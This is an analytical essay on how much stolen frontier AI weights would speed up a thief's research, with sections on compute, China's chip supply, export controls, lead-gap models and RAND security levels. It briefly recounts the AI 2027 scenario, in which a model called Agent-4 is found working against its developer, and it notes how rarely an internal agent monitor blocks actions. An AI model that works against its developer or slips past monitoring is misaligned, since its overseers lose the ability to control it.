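strength = r × e × c

Here r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, e is the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more capability, and c is the percentage gain in capability from 1% more algorithmic efficiency. If the strength is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, unless the developer adds people or chips. If it is above 1, each doubling takes less time.

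Better models can speed up the research that produces the next models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this loop sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, or about 60% of that threshold, and they see evidence that it is rising.

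The 9% relies on engineers' reported gains, so it is probably too high if engineers overestimate them. At Epoch's pace, the frontier gained about 15 points between the launch of Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025 and the company's March 2026 poll. A 9% gain per point compounds to a 3.6-fold increase over that period, close to the fourfold increase that staff reported. If their output had actually only doubled, the gain would be 4.7% per point and the loop's strength about 0.3. Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which would put its strength at 0.1 to 0.2, though he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

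Even a strong feedback loop, in which AI helps build better AI, can stall if AI can improve only some of the steps in training. Suppose training takes 100 units of computing power, split evenly between two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's computing power to a tenth reduces the total to 55 units, and no further improvement to it can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, than with new network designs.

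The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, he compares AI research to the kind of mathematics at which models recently became very good, where persistence uncovers many easy gains. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Both could be right for a while, because a persistent model could collect many easy gains before reaching the harder problems.

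### What a thief would lack

The developers measured these gains inside their own companies, but a thief should easily get part of them. Kirgis and colleagues used general-purpose agent software rather than a developer's internal system, and the agents still did all the engineering. A thief with a working research team could use the stolen model on his own code. Working without Anthropic's monitoring of its agents would hardly make him faster, since the monitor blocks only about one action in 47,000, and his agents would be more likely to damage his own systems.

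Other parts of a lab's research capability would not come with the weights. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at a time on its most-used internal platform, which its engineers have built up as the models improved, and a thief would have to build something similar. The thief would also lack the lab's records of past experiments, which help most with choosing what to try next, the task models do worst. The thief would need researchers to set goals and to step in when an agent goes wrong, as OpenAI's researchers had to in most of the longer tasks. East Germany's spying helped it most where its engineers were already good, and stolen weights would probably also be most useful to thieves who already have good researchers. A criminal group without AI researchers would get little research from the model, however much it speeds up Anthropic's work.

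No one has measured how much of the speed-up depends on the developer's tools and records. A direct test would give the same model to two equally good teams, only one of which has those tools and records, and compare their progress.

### A multiplier for a model stolen today

The evidence suggests that a leading developer's own multiplier in late 2026 is roughly 1.7 to 2.1, compared with doing the research without any AI. A thief with good researchers and enough chips who kept two thirds of the gain would get 1.5 to 1.7, so 1.6 is a reasonable central estimate. The thief's multiplier could be as low as 1.2 if Anthropic's measurements overstate the benefit of its models and much of that benefit depends on its own tools. It could reach 2.5 for an unreleased model stronger than those behind the published figures.

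Without the stolen weights, the thief could still use a free model about eight points behind the frontier, which has gained about 26 points since coding agents appeared. If every point had contributed equally to a multiplier of 1.6, the free model would give him about 1.4, and the theft would make his research only 1.2 times as fast as the free model would. Recent points have probably contributed more, because the share of work that Claude leads rose sharply in 2026. A fairer guess is therefore 1.3, with a range from 1.1 to about 1.6. The theft would add less if the model were already on sale, because he could rent it.

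These estimates could soon be out of date. *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi's commentary on the reactions to METR's report, puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a higher chance. If either is close to right, someone who steals a model at the end of 2027 could get a far larger multiplier and would depend much less on their own researchers.

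## How much computing power does a thief need to use a stolen research model?

The estimate that a thief's research would go about 1.3 times as fast with a stolen model as with a free one assumes that he has enough chips. He needs some to run copies of the model, which read, write code and propose experiments, and others to run the experiments. An experiment usually means training a smaller model with and without a proposed change and comparing the results. A thief with few chips can easily end up with more proposals than he can test.

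### Running the copies

The number of copies a thief can run at once depends on how many accelerators (chips built for AI, such as the H100) he has, how many tokens each one produces, and how fast each copy has to work:

copies = accelerators × tokens per second per accelerator ÷ tokens per second per copy

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) works through an example for AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI systems take over AI research by the end of 2027. He imagines a model with ten trillion weights on a specialised chip that can read its memory as fast as 200 H100s. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up five terabytes, which leaves room for the working memory of 440 copies. Each copy writes 45 tokens a second, so the chip produces 19,800 tokens a second. A thousand of these chips would run 440,000 copies.

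Dividing by 200 gives about 99 tokens a second per H100. Dean equates human thinking with ten words a second. A copy that writes 45 tokens a second, or about 34 words, is more than three times as fast and can run all night.

A small holder of the stolen model might have 760 H100s. Since November 2026, that is roughly the most that a data centre outside the United States can supply to a Chinese company without an American licence, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. At 99 tokens a second each, these chips could run about 1,700 copies. A large holder might draw on the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates is equivalent to 1.2 million H100s, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. That would run 2.6 million copies. Matching Anthropic's 30,000 agents would take about 13,600 H100s, or 1% of the rented pool.

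These are upper estimates, because real agents also read long files and chips sit idle between requests. Running each copy faster also uses the chips less efficiently. In Dean's example, the same thousand chips could run only 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second, and total output would fall by more than 90%. A small holder who reached a tenth of the estimate would still have 170 assistants working around the clock. That holder needs at least 63 H100s just to load the weights.

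### Running the experiments

Developers use far more computing power for experiments than for the final training of the models they release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, which here include every run that did not directly produce the weights of a public product. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

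Dean uses a narrower definition, counting training runs and the generation of training data separately. He expects a leading developer to spend 35% of its computing power on research experiments in late 2027, and only 6% on running the AI researchers that propose them. Running more researchers wouldn't be worthwhile, he argues, because they would lack the compute to test their ideas. Developers may already be moving toward this split. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

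An experiment takes longer the closer it has to be to full size. Dean forecasts that the largest training run ending in early 2027 will take 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. An H100 can do 10¹⁵ a second, and he assumes that developers get 30% of that in practice. The table uses these figures to show what each holder could do with all of its chips. The middle row is an assumed holding for a smaller state.

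| Computing power | Copies, if every chip runs the model | One experiment at 1% of the largest run | One experiment at 0.1% of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s | 1,700 | 28 years | 2.8 years |
| 20,000 H100s | 44,000 | 13 months | 39 days |
| 1.2 million H100s | 2.6 million | 6 days | 15 hours |

Smaller experiments need much less computing power, and they are enough to test many ideas. But some improvements show their full benefit only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the first stage of training by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale, compared with 1.5 at small scale. A thief who can test only on small models would underrate some good ideas without knowing it.

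### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Researchers can save compute by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and thinking harder about which to run. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function. In the version below, C is experiment compute, R is the amount of research work that people and AI systems do, and both count equally:

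pace of research = [½ × C^ρ + ½ × R^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well researchers and compute can replace each other. If σ is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportion, as a taxi firm needs one driver per car, and extra researchers add nothing without more compute. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra researchers help, but only up to a ceiling set by the compute. If σ is 1 or above, there is no such ceiling.

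In the table, the developer's pace is set to 1. The last column is for a thief with a fifth of that developer's experiment compute, roughly China's ratio to the United States in the Federal Reserve's estimate.

| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 10 times the researchers and the same compute | Pace with unlimited researchers and the same compute | Researchers the thief needs to match the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
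| 2.58 | 4.6 | No limit | 2.2 times as many |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit | 5 times as many |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 | 11 times as many |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 5.7 | About 350 times as many |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Cannot match |

The top and bottom rows both come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying a lot more compute per employee, that would suggest they could replace one with the other. Whitfill and Wu used this reasoning to estimate an elasticity of 2.58.

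Their other model counts how many experiments a company can afford to run at close to the size of the largest training run. Training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive, even though chips became cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this model was −0.10. In theory an elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The 90% estimate for the same company and year implies nine times as much research compute as final training compute, though it defines research more broadly. If the true ratio stayed constant, getting it wrong would matter little, but if it changed over the decade, both results could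 be wrong. The near-zero result depends more on this assumption, because a fixed ratio means that the number of large experiments a company can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu also warn about this, and a later paper they co-wrote with Cunningham and colleagues calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that compute is a weaker constraint than economic data suggest. An intelligence explosion is the sharp acceleration that might follow if advances in AI sped up AI research. Sceptics had cited an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At 0.71, even unlimited researchers could speed up AI progress less than sixfold without more compute. The paper's author finds a ceiling that low implausible and thinks the elasticity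 is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

One of his reasons is that a more efficient algorithm lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models and grow with them. The author answers that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments fell sharply, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity of 0 but weaker evidence for one close to 1, because companies were also hiring quickly and total compute was growing.

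He also notes that factories cannot run smaller versions of their experiments, and that manufacturing data provide no evidence about the effect of researchers becoming smarter. He bases his proposed limits on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers. Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer economic model, leaves bottlenecks in experiment compute to future work.

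The elasticity also determines whether a shortage of chips makes the stolen model more or less useful to a thief. Suppose a better model would make research 1.3 times as fast at a developer with plenty of compute. For a thief with a fifth of the developer's experiment compute, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.45 if the elasticity is 2.58, because good researchers can then help make up for the shortage. If the elasticity is 0.71, the speed-up is only 1.2, because the thief has too few chips to test proposals as fast as they come in.

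In either case, the thief is unlikely to catch up by running more copies. If copies did all the research and the developer used 6% of its computing power to run them, as in Dean's forecast, a thief with a fifth as much computing power would need 30% of his to run the same number. At an elasticity of 2.58, he would need 2.2 times as many copies, which would take 66%. If he also used 35% for experiments, as the developer does, he would have nothing left for training the next model.

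### How much computing power China has

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI development and China about 15%, and it expected those shares to change little through 2027. AI 2027 assumes that by the end of 2027 China will use about 12% of the world's AI computing power to develop advanced AI, up from 2% or 3% in 2024. In Dean's forecast, nearly all of that rise comes from China concentrating its existing chips in one national effort.

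Recent figures suggest that 12% is a high estimate. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the computing power that China can use to train the most advanced models, which puts the total at about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. That would be 9% of the 40 million that Dean forecast for the world at the end of 2026. But Dean assumed that the world's AI chip capacity would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, while Cunningham and colleagues cite a factor of 3.3. At the faster rate, the world would have about 93 million, and China's share would be 4%. If smaller clusters and weaker chips bring China's total to about 6 million, its share would be 6–15%, depending on the growth rate.

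These numbers are all rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives its estimate only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because nobody knows how much compute China rents or smuggles. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that Chinese companies will own less than 5% as much compute as American companies in 2026, and that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute China had.

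China's own factories do not make up the difference. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei shipped 572,000. The gap in total computing power is wider, because Huawei's chips are less powerful and Nvidia sells most of its chips outside China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

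### What the export controls change

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies responded by renting chips abroad. To limit this, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to have a licence to supply any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. Existing providers have ninety days to obtain one.

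ChinaTalk estimates that each additional tenth of rented computing power that the rule actually stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would require stopping more than half. Enforcement is uncertain because the rule exempts systems that recommend content, and intermediaries have long hidden who their customers are. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, though few thieves would want to load stolen American weights onto an American company's machines.

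Beijing also restricts supply by banning imports of some Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *China bans import of some Nvidia chips*. Chinese authorities have withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*. Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest domestic chips.

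Chip export controls make stolen weights harder to use but also more attractive. A company that lacks the computing power for the experiments behind a frontier model can skip them all by stealing the result. ChinaTalk raises the possibility that Chinese developers will step up their efforts to steal weights and methods now that they have lost access to chips.

### Three thieves

A state with China's resources could make good use of a stolen research model. If it pooled its 3.6 million H100-equivalents, it would have nearly the 4 million that Dean forecast for a leading American developer in 2026. Running 30,000 agents would take less than half a percent of the pool. The state could test the agents' proposals at close to the developer's scale and get most of the developer's speed-up. Pooling would mean taking chips from ByteDance, Alibaba and others that need them to serve customers. The state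 might also have to do without the third of the chips that are rented overseas, because their owners could discover what was running on them.

If five companies split the same chips equally instead of pooling them, each would have about a fifth of the leading developer's computing power. A company using the stolen model would do research 1.2 to 1.45 times as fast as it would with a free one, if the elasticity is between 0.71 and 2.58. Over a year, that would add the equivalent of two to five months of its own research. The stolen model would therefore help the company build later models, although the developer would still have more chips and models at least as good.

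A smaller state with 20,000 H100s could run more AI researchers than it could supply with compute for experiments. A tenth of its chips could run 4,400 copies, but all 20,000 chips would need more than a month for a single experiment at 0.1% of frontier size, and about a century for the largest training run Dean forecasts. The state could still fine-tune the stolen model for its own purposes and have the copies look for ways to run it more efficiently, since neither takes much compute. These improvements would keep the model useful for longer but would not produce a successor.

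A criminal group with 760 H100s, worth about $15 million at the cost per chip that Dean forecasts for 2026, could run 1,700 copies of the model for hacking or fraud, but could not realistically do frontier research with them. The model would stay as it was when stolen unless the group passed the weights to someone with more chips.

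## Can one theft erase a lead?

A state with China's chips could test most of what a stolen model proposed, so a theft would speed up its research. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a much stronger claim in Situational Awareness, his 2024 series of essays on the race to build AI as capable as people. He conceded that stealing GPT-4 would not do much for China without the recipe behind it. He most feared a later theft, of a model that could do AI research by itself, when an intelligence explosion was about to begin. Even if China had been far behind, he argued, it could immediately put copies of that model to work and start its own intelligence explosion, and "any lead the US had would vanish."

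People did the research that led to GPT-4's successors, so a thief who copied GPT-4 would have gotten the product without the researchers. Copying an automated researcher would give the thief both in a single file.

A theft would erase the lead permanently only if the stolen model could do nearly all the research, the thief had enough chips to run it and test its ideas, and the developer could not pull ahead again. Current models don't meet the first condition, since leading developers work at most about twice as fast with them and people still choose what research to pursue.

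Some people had told Aschenbrenner that the United States would stay ahead after a theft by being faster in other ways. He answered that China might build far more computing power and take fewer precautions, so equally good models could be enough for China to win. Both premises are guesses about the future. China currently has perhaps 4–15% of the world's AI computing power.

Aschenbrenner also expected American developers to be years ahead if they could keep their methods secret, but the best Chinese and open-weight models are only six or seven months behind. Leaks may be part of the reason, and he thought leaks were the most likely way for China to stay competitive. But a theft today could erase a lead of only those six or seven months.

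### A simple model of the gap

To see what a theft does to a lead, we can measure progress in months of ordinary research, meaning what a developer achieves in a month without help from AI. A developer with a progress multiplier of 3 makes three such months of progress in every calendar month. If the thief starts G months behind, the gap after t calendar months is:

gap = G + t × (leader's multiplier − thief's multiplier)

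The numbers in this example are invented. The thief starts six months behind, and the leader's multiplier is 3. Without the theft, the thief's multiplier is 1, so the gap after a year is 6 + 12 × 2 = 30 months. If the stolen model raises his multiplier to 2, the gap is 18 months. If he can also build his next models directly on the copy, he starts level with the leader and is 12 months behind after a year.

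The table's last two columns convert the gap into calendar time. One shows how long ago the leader was where the thief is now, and the other shows how long the leader could stop all research before the thief caught up.

| What the thief does | Thief's multiplier | Gap after a year (months of ordinary research) | Leader was at this point | Leader could stop for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 1 | 30 | 10 months ago | 30 months |
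| Builds on the copy but gets no research help from it | 1 | 24 | 8 months ago | 24 months |
| Gets research help but does not build on the copy | 2 | 18 | 6 months ago | 9 months |
| Does both | 2 | 12 | 4 months ago | 6 months |
| Does both and has as many chips as the leader | 3 | 0 | Level | 0 |

In the bottom row, the theft closes the gap permanently. A thief whose multiplier rises only to 2 keeps falling behind, but half as fast as without the theft. A thief who builds on the copy without any research help gains six months at the start and then falls behind as fast as before. A criminal group with no researchers and few chips would stay in the top row even with the weights.

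After a year, the thief who gets only research help is still six months behind, as on the day of the theft, but the gap in research has tripled. The time lag and the research gap are both valid measures, so people who use different ones can disagree about whether a theft worked.

The fourth row is probably too generous, because the weights reveal only part of the developer's methods. The gap after a year would then be between 12 and 18 months.

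The copy alone can't put the thief ahead of the company that made it. To overtake the leader, he needs something the leader lacks, such as more chips or techniques of his own that work well with the stolen model. He could also skip safety tests that slow the leader down. If any of these raised his multiplier to 3.5, he would be six months ahead after a year.

Better security also slows a developer down. Aschenbrenner thinks a developer should accept being 10% slower to keep its secrets. A 10% slowdown would lower the leader's multiplier from 3 to 2.7 and shrink its lead by 3.6 months over the year, compared with 12 and 18 months for the thefts in the third and fourth rows.

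### Followers learn from the leader without stealing

According to this formula, a slower developer falls further behind every month. But Chinese and open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier, even though American developers have better models to help with their research. Followers read published papers, hire people from leading companies, distil those companies' models and learn from each release what is possible.

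We can add this to the model by letting the follower close a fixed share of the remaining gap each month:

monthly change in gap = leader's multiplier − thief's multiplier − catch-up rate × gap

The gap then stops growing once it equals the difference between the two multipliers divided by the catch-up rate. For late 2026, reasonable estimates of the multiplier are about 1.9 for the leader and 1.2 for a rival using a free model. If the gap between them holds steady at six months, the rival must be closing about 12% of it each month. The table uses 10%. Its lower three rows use the late 2026 estimates, with a multiplier of 1.6 for a well-equipped thief.

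| Leader's and thief's multipliers | Starting gap | Gap after a year, no catch-up | Gap after a year, with catch-up | Gap in the long run, with catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1, no theft | 6 | 30 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 and 2, research help only | 6 | 18 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 and 2, also builds on the copy | 0 | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| 1.9 and 1.2, no theft | 6 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 1.9 and 1.6, research help only | 6 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
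| 1.9 and 1.6, also builds on the copy | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Starting from the copy helps the thief for a while, but the benefit wears off, as the ageing argument predicts. A higher multiplier on research speed keeps the gap smaller for as long as it lasts. But the stolen model stays the same while the leader's models improve, so the thief has to build better research models to sustain the multiplier.

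By the estimates for late 2026, stealing a leading model would help a well-equipped state but would not erase the lead. A year later, the state would be two to four months behind, instead of about seven without the theft.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, models a leader and a follower in more detail. It tracks the gaps between two economies in AI quality, AI use and hardware, and in some versions also capital. Across thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, technology spread fast enough in some for the follower to catch up, while in others even a modest lead grew into lasting dominance.

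Sytsma's results depend on AI that companies can rely on and that can fully replace human workers, which is more advanced than today's. They still suggest that stolen weights would close the gap in quality but leave the leader with more chips and customers. In some of the simulations, those advantages are enough for it to pull away again.

### When the leader keeps accelerating

The leader's multiplier will not stay at 3 if each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose the leader and the thief would develop the same series of models, but the thief works at two thirds of the leader's speed because he has fewer chips. If the leader needs 12 months after the theft to fully automate its research, the thief needs 18 and finishes six months after the leader. Without the theft, he would first have to repeat the leader's last six months of work before the theft, which would take him nine months.

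| Months from the theft until the leader automates its research | Thief's delay with the theft | Thief's delay without it | Share of the lead erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 months | 11 months | 82% |
| 12 | 6 months | 15 months | 60% |
| 24 | 12 months | 21 months | 43% |

The theft saves the thief nine months in every row. That is most of the lead if the leader is about to automate its research, but less than half if the leader is two years away. Aschenbrenner was describing the first case, where his claim is nearly right. It would be completely right only if the thief could also match the leader's speed.

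An intelligence explosion could greatly increase what a rival gains from stealing a model. Forethought thinks better software could bring a 100,000-fold gain within a year. At the ordinary pace, with computing needs halving every eight months, the same gain would take about eleven years. A rival working at that pace would end the year about ten years behind the leader. A rival that stole the model at the start and worked at two thirds of the leader's speed would reach the 100,000-fold gain six months after the leader.

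Progress in software can't accelerate forever, and its limits help followers catch up. AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes an example in which AI makes research 100 times faster. The cost of training a given model then halves about every four days, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers run out of improvements.

Suppose that in the first example both sides face such a limit, 54 months of ordinary research beyond the leader's starting point. The leader reaches it after 18 months. A thief who builds on the copy with a multiplier of 2 reaches it after 27 months, and a rival who steals nothing and has a multiplier of 1 reaches it after 60. The theft therefore cuts the leader's time alone at the limit from 42 months to 9. How much that matters depends on whether the leader could use the extra 33 months to gain a lasting advantage.

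### The theft of Agent-2

AI 2027, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, tells the story of such a theft, with dates and multipliers for how much AI speeds up research. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The multipliers cover only progress in algorithms, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors take to be about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from using more computing power, which AI systems doing research do not speed up.

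Agent-1, OpenBrain's first research model, gives the company a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026. An improved version later raises this to 2, and Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, but China, which has been about six months behind, steals the weights in February. OpenBrain notices the theft, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The President also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do no serious immediate damage.

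By June, OpenBrain has a better model, Agent-3, and a multiplier of 10. In August its multiplier is 25 and China's is 10. China is now two months behind, but it has only 10% of the world's computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20%, and its AI progress is half as fast. Its leaders expect the gap to widen.

China's lag in calendar time has therefore shrunk from six months to two. But China is further behind in research than it was before the theft, because OpenBrain made about a year of ordinary progress in algorithms in the six months before the theft and almost three years of it in the two months before August. Without the theft, China would have been much worse off. If it had stayed six months behind, its multiplier in August would have been 3, the same as OpenBrain's in February.

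If China had worked at half OpenBrain's speed since February, it would have been three months behind in August, but it was two. The gap may have been smaller because a spy was still passing on OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets that summer, or because China's speed was closer to OpenBrain's at first.

*AI 2027* is fairly confident about the theft itself. Its accompanying group exercise starts in April 2027, when China already has the weights, because this is considered the last point in the story that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. *AI 2027* considers it unlikely that any American company will have good enough security to stop China by then. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reports that security professionals polled at workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. It expects the American government to learn of the theft within a month and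 help the developer, but estimates that raising the developer's security level from 3 to 5 would still take about a year.

### Stealing more than once

A reader of the scenario found it naive to assume that China could steal the weights only once or twice, especially since it could also distil the models. One of the authors replied that a second theft was very plausible and that including only one had been a toss-up. They had thought that OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft much harder, and that China, only two or three months behind, would gain too little from it to justify the effort. Another commenter, who had read a draft, guessed that China would have succeeded again. He pointed out that OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, so two thefts would give China most of them.

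Repeated theft limits the gap because it can grow only between thefts. A thief who copies the leader's newest model every four months is never more than four calendar months behind, however fast the leader moves. With multipliers of 3 for the leader and 2 for the thief, the gap in research would grow to four months before each theft returned it to zero. After a single theft, it would reach 12 months within a year. If the thief stole every four months but did no research of his own, the gap would still never exceed 12 months.

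A thief who copied a new model every few months could stay close to the leader with few chips for experiments. Intruders can go undetected for a long time, as they did in the SolarWinds breach, but each new theft gives the developer another chance to notice. Relying on theft could also weaken the thief's own research, as it did in East Germany. Once the developer stopped the thefts, the thief would have to continue with his own researchers and methods.

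### What the authors have revised

The AI Futures Project graded its 2025 predictions in February 2026. According to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, progress was about 65% of what AI 2027 had predicted, but the speed-up in research from using AI was only 17% of the prediction. Someone replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast.

The project has since forecast faster progress. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as AI so useful for software engineering that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for that work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The November update was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence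 Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

In his commentary on the November update, thezvi agrees with its direction but thinks some people are overreacting. He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, though he would be surprised if nothing close to a fully automated AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

Some of AI 2027's assumptions now look about right. China is about six months behind, and the leading developer's multiplier is probably close to the 2 that the scenario gives for the end of 2026. The scenario's later rise to 10 and then 25 within months is untested, and most of the theft's effect in the story depends on it. If multipliers stayed near 2, the stolen Agent-2 would help China about as much as the estimates for late 2026 suggest, and the lead would shrink by a few months.

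The August update also changed the project's model to account for the training a developer must do before it can use a software improvement. That training takes longer for a thief with few chips, even if his copies of the stolen model find improvements as quickly as the leader's do.

### One dominant power or several?

If nobody steals the weights and research speeds up sharply, one company, or the government that controls it, could end up years ahead of everyone else. Nobody knows how big a lead it would need to dominate its rivals. Aschenbrenner thinks that once a country has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a lead of even months could give it a decisive military advantage. In the AI 2027 scenario, American defence officials consider whether a six-month lead would let one country use cyberattacks to leave an opponent blind and defenceless.

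It is hard to argue that a theft would prevent dominance without knowing how long a lead must be to be decisive. A thief who ends up four months behind has still lost if a lead of a few months is enough, but has kept his country in the contest if it takes a lead of years. A theft is most likely to leave several powers in competition if the thief has nearly as many chips as the leader, or if progress slows before the leader can turn its advantage into military or economic control.

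The leader could also become dominant without an intelligence explosion. In Sytsma's simulations, companies learn from wide use of their AI and spend their earnings on more hardware, so the lead grows by itself. A follower can delay or avoid this kind of dominance if it acts while the gap is small, but it has much less chance once an intelligence explosion is under way. This suggests that a thief who steals the weights late would then have to invest heavily in other things as well.

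Aschenbrenner worried that Russia, Iran and North Korea would also get the weights. That would give more states dangerous abilities, but it probably wouldn't make them equal competitors. In AI 2027, Russia tries to steal Agent-2 and fails, and it can do little with stolen algorithmic secrets because it has no large AI project. A state with 20,000 H100s could use a copied model for cyberattacks, but would need help to build the next one. Rough parity after a theft would therefore most likely be between the United States and China.

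A theft could also reduce the number of powerful companies within the leading country. In the scenario, the White House plans to take data centres from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain if the country's lead is in danger. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

In AI 2027, China fears losing the race and wants an agreement to limit AI, but American diplomats don't take up its approaches. With a smaller lead, the United States might be more willing to negotiate, or it might decide it has to race harder.

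### How much time a small lead leaves

Aschenbrenner's other argument applies even if the United States stays ahead. He wrote that a lead of one to two years would give a developer a reasonable margin to make its most powerful models safe, while a lead of one to two months would mean an arms race with no such margin. A theft that shortened the lead could therefore make the outcome more dangerous for everyone.

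AI 2027 describes a scenario in which OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs, in the autumn of 2027, that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is working against it. They want to stop using Agent-4 until they know more. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so slowing down would give up America's lead. The scenario has two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it doesn't.

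In the first gap example, the leader could stop for 30 months without a theft. If the thief both built on the copy and used it for research, the leader could stop for only six. The theft cuts the time available for safety work to a fifth, but the research gap only to two fifths. The time shrinks more than the gap because the thief starts closer behind and, with a higher multiplier, also closes the remaining gap faster.

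A larger lead only makes such a pause possible. A company with a year's lead over China could still refuse to pause because of its American competitors, and the leading model currently stays in first place for about seven weeks. To use a lead over China for safety work, the American companies would have to agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a proposal for limiting the pace of frontier AI by changing how developers use their computing power. The limit would not bind a thief who held a recent copy of the weights. With a multiplier of 2, he would close six months of the gap during a three-month pause.

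## Which secrets need the strongest protection, and from when?

A developer who thinks that stolen models age quickly would protect each new model until free models can match it, usually six to nine months. Only abilities that free models may never acquire, such as serious help with biological weapons, would need protection for longer. A developer who thinks that a stolen model can help build its successors would worry more about when the theft happens. A theft shortly before AI systems take over research could erase most of the developer's lead, so security would have to be at its best by then.

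The two views also imply different thieves, because a government will spend more to steal a model that can do research than to steal one that will soon be out of date.

### How much a thief would spend

RAND's five security levels correspond to five kinds of attacker. The table follows the summary by Dean.

| Level | Attacker | Budget | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
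| 2 | Professional hackers with no special interest in the target | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | About 10 people for several months |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by state intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | About 100 people for a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | About 1,000 people for several years |

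Dean counts a developer as having reached a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping such an attacker from taking a frontier model's weights within two months.

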